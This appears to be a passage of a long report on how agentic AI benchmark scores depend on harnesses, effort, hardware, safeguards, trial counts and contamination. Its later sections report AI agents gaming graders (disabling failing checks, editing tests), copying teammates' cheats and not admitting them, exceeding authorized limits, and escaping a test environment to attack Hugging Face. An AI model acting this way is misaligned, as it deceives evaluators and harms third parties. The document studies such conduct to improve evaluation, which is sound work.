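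Each figure is reasonable on its own, but OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol in the same row and mentions the changed settings only in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

The Standard harness isn't neutral either, because it hurts a model that keeps its plans in private reasoning more than one that writes good notes. If Sol's 7.8% rose in the same proportion as its score on the public games, it would reach about 22%. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% in the same table, so some of its lead over Sol may come from the harness rather than a difference in agentic ability. Opus 5 might also gain from a harness built for it. ARC Prize plans to publish results from both kinds of harness from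 now on.

### What a harness contributes

A harness supplies the agent's tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

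The format of the documents can also affect the score. OfficeQA Pro tests models on questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text. Databricks, which made the test, supplied them as images and got 57.9% from Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The safeguards may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic warns that every model scores substantially lower when it has to read the original files.

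Harnesses also differ in what they let an agent remember. A summary of earlier work saves space, but it can leave out why a fix failed. OpenAI has therefore added an experimental feature to Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, including details that aren't in the notes.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared harnesses more systematically. It tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, using more than one harness for some of them. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for coding scored higher than a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, a specialized harness did so in 9 of 12.

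On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Using either harness for every model would therefore favour one company. Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse and GPT-5 with SeeAct were only two percentage points apart in accuracy, but the first cost $1,577 and the second cost $171.

How a harness handles errors matters too. One harness in the study, for scientific programming, runs the agent's code, shows it any errors and lets it try again. Across three benchmarks, agents that repaired a failed tool call or a missed instruction during a trial were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that the repairs caused the success, because errors may be easier to repair on easier tasks.

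A harness can also lower an agent's score if its instructions conflict with the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models wrote an explanation in the answer field, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

The effect of the harness is sometimes small. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, each plus or minus 2.3 points. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page still reports results for each pairing of model and agent software, since a model's name alone doesn't identify what the testers ran.

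### Several agents on one task

Some harnesses run several copies of a model at once. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, the search test, when it worked alone and 93.3% when it could create helpers. The lead agent gave each helper part of the job and kept working while the helpers searched.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work, because the token limits differed. The single agent had a limit of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each agent in the group had a limit of 1 million, but the lead could create any number of helpers. A fixed team of ten is a better test because its combined limit was also 10 million, and it scored 4.2 points higher than the single agent. Most of the gain therefore seems possible without a higher limit, although larger teams used more tokens.

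On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without its source code, a team of five copies of Mythos 5 scored 7.9 points higher than a single copy. Each copy had the same budget as the single agent, so the team had five times as much in total. A single agent with that larger budget might have closed some of the gap.

Teams can also save time. Anthropic estimates that the ten-agent team was 2.7 times as fast as the single agent on BrowseComp overall. But on questions that earlier Claude models had usually answered correctly, the team was slower, typically working at 0.8 times the single agent's speed. Those questions took little time to begin with, and coordinating the agents used up the time saved by searching in parallel.

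### Effort, time and cost

A developer has to choose an effort level for each published score. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort level, so two scores in the same row can come from different effort levels.

Higher effort doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues tested four 2025 models at lower and higher effort: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy" in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect, accuracy would fall in about half of the comparisons by chance, so the result is better evidence of an unreliable benefit than of harm. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the finding is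 weak evidence about current models, which can reason for much longer.

Among newer models, raising effort to the highest setting often improves scores little. On GDPval-AA v2, Claude Fable 5.1's Elo rating was 18 points higher at max effort than at xhigh, the next setting down, which was within the margin of error. The xhigh setting used about 25% fewer tokens.

Plotting score against cost per task shows how each increase in effort changes both, and it can reverse a ranking based on best scores. On FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, Claude Fable 5's best score is 1.3 points above Fable 5.1's, but Fable 5 needed xhigh effort to reach it, while Fable 5.1 peaked at medium. With both at medium effort, Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher and cost about half as much per task. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice unless the user is willing to pay for more effort.

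A small lead can also look unimportant once cost is considered. The coding company Cursor measured score and cost on CursorBench 3.2.0, which uses tasks typical of its product. At max effort, Fable 5 beat Opus 5 by 70.5% to 70.0% but cost roughly twice as much. Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% at $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 67.2% at $5.69.

Kapoor and colleagues compare accuracy and cost using a *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that give the best accuracy for a given budget. On average, fewer than a third of the models they tested were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the cost.

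A model's price can change even when the model doesn't. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which would move it along any cost curve. Token counts are more stable, but they don't reflect differences in price between models. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but for dollars on only one. Reports should therefore include both token counts and dollar costs.

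A time limit is another kind of budget, and the harness can use up some of it. An agent that runs out of time fails the task, even if its next command would have solved it. Anthropic stopped using the Terminus 2 harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 because the way it waits for commands to finish caused 2.7 times as many timeouts as another harness did at xhigh effort.

### The computer underneath

A coding agent installs software and runs programs during a test, so it can fail because the computer runs out of memory, whereas an MMLU score doesn't depend on the computer's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic ran the experiment after noticing that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of computer errors, most of them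 unrelated to the model's ability.

Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark specifies how much each task should get. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded this amount, even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient.

Anthropic compared six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The effect had two stages:

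- Between 1x and 3x the specified resources, computer errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway.
- Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory was now helping agents solve tasks that they couldn't have solved before.

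The total gap between the strictest and most generous settings was 6 percentage points. For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science tools. This works with generous limits, but with strict limits the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only basic tools, and they can succeed with either setting. Raising the limits therefore lets the test reward good use of heavy software as well as economical methods.

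The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this. It recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with scepticism unless the testers document and match their setups.

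Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. They fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two because models refused to do them.

Users can tell from the new version numbers whether old scores are still valid. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means testers must run the agents again. A change in the second means they only need to regrade the old trials, and a change in the third doesn't affect scores.

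The changes seem to have worked fairly well. In Anthropic's own runs, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. But budgets can still matter. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The testers hadn't enabled a higher limit that might have helped.

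### The model or the product?

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, both at maximum effort in Claude Code. They are the same underlying model, so the difference comes from Fable 5.1's stricter *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse.

For the previous pair of models, Anthropic reported that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at high effort, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard intervened and Claude Opus 4.8 finished the task. The gap between the two scores would probably have been larger with a weaker substitute, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% by itself.

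Safeguards added after a model's release can also change its score. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.5% in June on APEX-SWE, Mercor's test of software engineering. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score had fallen to 54.8%.

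Nearly all the loss was in tasks that involve diagnosing faults from logs and other system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for building and connecting systems fell by only 2 points, and Fable 5's score on Mercor's separate test of professional work hardly changed. This supports Mercor's view that the classifier was responsible, because looking for a fault in a system can resemble looking for a way to attack it. A general decline in the model would probably have affected the other tasks too.

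Testers also have to decide how to score a refusal. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published results for Fable 5 under two rules. Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and fell from second place to 94th. About two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score therefore came from Opus 4.8.

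Anthropic has used both rules in the same document. When a safeguard intervened in its September tests, Fable 5.1 got zero for the task on OSWorld 2.0, while on most other tests a weaker Claude model took over.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A researcher studying how fast AI is improving, or what a model could do if misused, needs the score without safeguards. A company choosing software needs the score of the product it will get, including any refusals. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A benchmark with many tasks in fields that the safeguards flag will overstate how much performance most customers lose, but a security engineer could lose much more than the average score suggests.

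Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic publish scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, along with how often safeguards intervened on each test. This would serve both kinds of reader. The product's score would need a date, though, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time.

### Settings that a report must state

Two agentic scores are comparable only if the following settings match, or if the testers have shown that the differences don't matter:

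- The exact model, the date of the test and the benchmark version, including any tasks that the testers changed or left out.
- The harness and its version, with its tools, its method of storing earlier work and the number of agents.
- The effort level, the limits on time, steps and tokens, and the average cost per task in both tokens and dollars.
- The memory and processing power for each task, and what happens when an agent exceeds them.
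- The safeguards in force, how often they intervened, and whether a refusal counted as a failure or passed to another model.
- The grader, the scoring rule and the number of trials.

Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 meets most of these requirements. Anthropic gives the harness, effort level and number of trials, and the benchmark fixes the time and memory limits. But Anthropic doesn't say how many trials the safeguards interrupted, so readers can't tell whether the 5-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came from a few interrupted trials that nearly all failed or from many that mostly still succeeded.

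## How many trials does a trustworthy score need?

Even when testers keep the harness, budget and machine the same, an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent on a SWE-bench Verified task that called for a small addition to Django. The model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, was zero in both runs. The runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and inserted the new code where it broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

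The study tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

Many newer benchmarks have far fewer than 500 tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, so one task is worth 1.5 points. Repeating a test also takes a long time. FrontierSWE v2 has only 34 tasks, but five trials of each take up to 3,400 hours of agent time.

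### At least once or every time

To estimate *pass@k* (the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds) and *pass^k* (the chance that all *k* do, a measure that comes from τ-bench), a tester runs *n* trials of a task, counts the *c* successes, and considers every group of *k* trials that could be drawn from the *n*. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of such groups,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

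pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 7 of 10 trials and *k* is 3. The 10 trials can form 120 different groups of three. Only one group consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five groups consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. The benchmark's score on either metric is the average over all its tasks.

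Counting groups of trials is less biased than cubing the success rate, though cubing is simpler. Cubing 70% gives 34% for pass^3, but the 70% is an estimate from ten trials, and cubing an uncertain estimate gives too high an answer on average.

Anthropic advises developers to choose between the measures according to the product. A programmer who can run tests on five proposed fixes and keep one that works should use pass@5. This measure is useful only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt. A company whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day without review needs pass^k. Someone who will give an agent many different jobs, once each, can use the ordinary average, pass@1, to estimate how many will succeed.

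The two measures can differ widely for the same model. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 41% all five times. A user who can't tell which answers are right has to check them all, so the agent saves less work.

### Failures repeat

If every trial had the same independent chance of success, pass^k would equal pass@1 raised to the power k. An agent with a 75% success rate would then succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). Real agents are much more consistent than that.

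In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) tested models on 507 business workflows, such as retail and insurance requests. The table compares their results, and one from Bjarnason and colleagues, with what we would expect if every trial were independent and had the same success rate.

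| Model and test | pass@1 | *k* | pass^k if trials were independent | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld subset | 87.2% | 5 | 50% | 84% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 10% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, business workflows | 66.5% | 20 | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3, business workflows | 57.4% | 20 | Under 0.01% | 17.6% |

The calculation fails because tasks differ in difficulty and so don't share one success rate, though trials of the same task may still be independent of each other. Astra passed 42 of the 50 tasks in all five trials, passed two others four times, and never passed the remaining six. Retrying therefore hardly helped, and pass@5 was only 88.0%. The Artificial Analysis office test showed the same pattern. Across four models, items that a model got wrong on every attempt accounted for 29% to 54% of its losses.

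Some agents are less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, in 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, so an agent's total can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. Averages can also understate how much models differ in consistency. In Guy's test, Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on pass@1 but by 30 on pass^20.

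### How large is the error in a score?

The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far the score typically falls from the true value. About 95% of the time, the true value is within two standard errors of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the standard error by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks.

Let *p* be an agent's own success rate on a task. A score varies for two reasons:

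- The sample may contain unusually easy or hard tasks. The size of this effect depends on Var(*p*), the variance of the success rates.
- The agent may be lucky or unlucky on the tasks it gets. A single pass-or-fail trial has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *k* trials of the task divides this by *k*.

The two variances add up, and averaging over *N* tasks divides the total by *N*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

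√( [Var(*p*) + E(*p*(1 − *p*)) / *k*] / *N* ),

where E means the average over tasks. More trials shrink only the second term.

On a test of 70 tasks, an agent might have a 90% chance of passing each task in one half and a 10% chance of passing each task in the other. Every success rate is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so Var(*p*) is 0.4², or 0.16. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.09 for every task. With one trial per task, the standard error is √((0.16 + 0.09) / 70), or 6.0 percentage points. The last column of the table leaves out Var(*p*), for readers who care only about these 70 tasks.

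| Trials per task | Error for tasks like these | Error for these 70 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 4.8 points | 0 |

The two columns give the errors for two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, calls performance on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that benchmark accuracy matters only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. A company choosing a coding agent will use it on tasks outside the 70 in the benchmark, so it needs the larger error.

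Even the larger error may be too small. The formula assumes a random sample of tasks, but developers pick tasks by hand, often because current models fail them. The formula can't account for types of work the developers left out.

### Two error figures from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published standard errors for two benchmarks of almost the same size. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks, and its standard error was ±3.5 to 4.5 points with 10 or 12 trials per task. On two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded in either at least 80% or at most 20% of its trials. Anthropic concluded that most of the uncertainty came from the tasks and not from variation between runs. The invented example has a slightly larger standard error, 4.9 points, partly because it has no tasks of medium difficulty.

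For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported an error of only ±1.6 to 2 points with 10 or 15 trials per task. That could be the full error only if each model had nearly the same chance of success on every task, which is very unlikely. Anthropic probably treated every trial as a separate task. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990 trials, which would then give an error of √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990), or 1.6 points. The same calculation for Claude Mythos 5.1, with 660 trials, gives 1.9.

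Miller, of Anthropic, had warned against this shortcut, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the pool. If success rates vary as much on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as on the science version, the error for the wider pool is roughly 4.5 points. For the 66 tasks alone, the published error is probably too large. Wang makes a related criticism of an earlier Terminal-Bench paper, whose confidence intervals covered only the variation between runs.

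A small gap between two models' scores can change considerably even when the tasks stay the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by 4.3 points in Anthropic's runs and by 8.6 points on the public leaderboard, which used three trials per task.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models take the same test, a hard task tends to lower both scores. Comparing them task by task removes much of this shared effect. For each task, the tester subtracts one model's average score from the other's. The standard error of the lead is then

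√( Var(*d*) / *N* ),

where *d* is the difference on a task.

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Both pass 48 and both fail 40. A alone passes seven and B alone passes five, so A scores 55% and B scores 53%. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives A's lead a standard error of 7.0 points. Comparing the models task by task reduces it to 3.5 points, which is still larger than the 2-point lead. The models' results differ on only 12 tasks, and if each model were equally likely to be the one that passed, A would pass at least seven of them 39% of the time.

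Readers of a launch table usually can't do this calculation, because developers seldom publish results for each task. Wang's rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, is that with one trial per task, the paired error is about the same as the error of one model's own score, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 57.9% to 55.8%. With one trial per task, the rule gives an error of 6.1 points on that gap. If both scores were averages over 15 trials, the error could fall to 1.6 points at best, assuming differences between tasks contributed nothing. Even then, two equally good models would show a gap of at least 2.1 points almost one time in five. By contrast, Fable 5.1's lead of 18.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is about three times the error even with a single trial. Picking the highest of several noisy scores, as OpenAI does across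 effort levels, also tends to overstate a model's result.

Anthropic's table has an even smaller gap. On the 300 problems of SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 5 scored 89.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 89.1%, averaged over five trials. The error is between 0.8 and 1.8 points, depending on how much the extra trials helped, so this is effectively a tie. Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Fable 5 could be convincing if the error is near the low end of that range, but not if it is near the high end. Anthropic would have to publish results for each problem for readers to tell which is the case.

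Comparing more models creates more chances for a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing every pair separately means making many comparisons, and proposes analysing all the models together. Six models, for example, form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 15 comparisons would produce an average of 0.75 false alarms.

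### How many are enough?

The number of trials needed depends on what the score is for. Running more trials is enough to make a comparison of agents on a fixed set of tasks reliable. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a typical amount of variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

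More trials soon stop helping a tester find out which agent is better at similar tasks. In the 70-task example, going from one trial to five lowers the error from 6.0 points to 5.0, and no number of further trials can bring it below 4.8. A tester with money left should therefore add tasks. Under one set of assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Under the same assumptions, a test with 70 questions has that chance only if the difference is at least about 11 points.

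Adding tasks can be too expensive, and some developers are trying to use fewer. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks to represent the whole set, which cut running time by 85%. For models they had not used to choose the tasks, scores on the 50 differed from scores on the full set by an average of 2.2 points. This is accurate enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to rank agents whose scores are only a point or two apart.

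Measuring reliability takes repeated trials, because the estimator for pass^k requires at least *k* trials of every task. Guy's pass^20 scores therefore require at least 10,140 trials per model.

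## How do leaked answers, cheating and saturation distort scores?

Running more trials reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if an agent keeps passing for the wrong reason. Under contamination, the model may have memorized the answer, and under reward hacking, it passes without doing the task as intended. Even when every pass is genuine, scores on a saturated benchmark are little help in judging which leading model is better.

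### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on public text and code, which can include benchmark tasks and their solutions. Coding tests are especially exposed because many of their tasks come from real projects whose fixes are online. A model that reproduces a fix from its training data gets the same score as one that works it out, which is partly why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

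Testers can write new tasks, as DeepSWE's developers did, but this takes a lot of skilled work, and the tasks may end up in the training data of later models. They can keep the tasks private, but then outsiders can't check them for faults, and outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and OSWorld. Or they can build tasks from events after the model's training. Such tasks can be public, but they go out of date as developers train new models, and there may not be enough recent events to build many.

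ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. In OpenAI's September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models might have learned about these vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built another version from 20 vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

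Leakage could explain much of Astra's 61-point drop, but the newer tasks may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test's conditions. If eight of the 20 newer tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be 60%, and Astra would have achieved about two thirds of that. With only 20 tasks, the standard error could also be as large as 11 points. Test settings also affect scores. Sol's 5.5% partly reflects a limit of 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

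Testing a model whose training ended before either set of vulnerabilities became public could separate leakage from difficulty. The model couldn't have memorized either set, so a gap between its two scores would come from difficulty or chance. But a model that old might score close to zero on both, so human experts could attempt both sets instead. OpenAI's announcement includes no such comparison, so I would treat 61 points as a rough upper limit on the effect of leakage. Memory can't explain all of Astra's ability, because it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

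### Passing without doing the work

In an exam, a model can only write an answer, so it can't open the answer key or interfere with the marking. An agent can run code, open files and often use the internet. Its grader usually checks only the final result, so the agent still passes if it reaches that result in a way the task's author didn't intend.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, described two kinds of cheating in November 2025. In *solution contamination*, the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates, such as a published solution to the same problem. New tasks don't always prevent this, because someone may post a solution after the model's training ends. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without solving the problem. In one task, a bug made a check inside a program fail, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of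 fixing the bug.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example, o4-mini gamed the grader on five and o3 looked up newer code on two. Failed attempts were much more common. Some models edited the tests that would grade their work, but the grader restored the originals before running them.

Later models have cheated successfully far more often than earlier ones on at least one benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing trials on five agentic benchmarks. It confirmed cheating only if the transcript showed how the agent got around the task, that the agent did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, on tasks that the compared models had passed.

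| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts as cheated if the model cheated in any of its passing attempts, so the share of individual attempts that involved cheating may be lower. The figures can't be used to correct developers' published scores, which come from other runs. Models also differed in their access to the internet and to the projects' history, so the sharp fall for the newest models may reflect these settings as well as behaviour. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest share was 12.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating seems to depend heavily on which shortcuts a benchmark leaves open.

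Cheating can also reverse a ranking. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 that Fable 5.1 didn't pass. If we exclude each model's passes with confirmed cheating, Fable 5 keeps 13 and Fable 5.1 keeps 32, even though the comparison includes only tasks that Fable 5 had passed, which favors Fable 5.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash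 is much too large to be chance.

Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts that have little to do with fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's passes on other benchmarks are false.

Cheating can also cause damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has since used a test based on the incident to measure whether a model stays within its authorized limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

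Teams of agents may be especially prone to cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. If a team outscores a single agent, testers should check whether its members copied a cheat from each other.

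### Preventing and catching cheats

The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcut, for example by cutting off internet access or deleting solutions left in the environment. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks that the Laguna developer used were open to cheating. The developer removed leaked solutions from the affected environments before testing its models.

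It is hard to close every route to protected material. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a repair blocked one route but left a readable copy elsewhere. In seven new attempts, one agent read the copy. The researchers therefore recommend testing each repair with fresh agents as well as repeating the original cheat.

Removing a shortcut can also show how much models depended on it. One task in Agents' Last Exam requires a digital description of a robot's parts and joints, and three models had passed it by finding an existing description online. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access, the same models passed only one of nine attempts. But blocking access can make a test less realistic, since people usually have the internet at work. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so agents could install the software they needed.

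*Held-out tests*, which the agent never sees, make it harder to tailor work to the grader, but they don't stop an agent from copying a published solution, because a correct copy will pass them. In their study of agents improving scientific models, Zhong and colleagues combined hidden data with an audit of transcripts, which found no cheating. Three other agents repeated the audit on half of the runs, partly to check that the auditor wasn't favouring its own model family, and they found no cheating either.

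Testers can also tell agents not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles with different instructions. Without a warning, the models attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks. A plain instruction not to cheat reduced this to 18.6%, and a stern one that threatened automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, but it isn't enough by itself.

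Another option is to score cheating as failure. In the runs without a warning, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% with no sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the second figure. Counting only clean passes prevents cheating from raising a score, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a warning, only eight of them cleanly, but with the plain instruction it passed 20, all cleanly. Where possible, testers should remove the shortcut and run the task again.

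Testers first have to find the cheating, which usually means reviewing transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 transcripts of research agents, most containing cheats that the researchers had inserted. The median transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands involved in cheating was one. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model judge often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added automatic searches for suspicious actions and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

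Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested sometimes attempted to cheat. The models didn't consistently admit it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, but says only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them.

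### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

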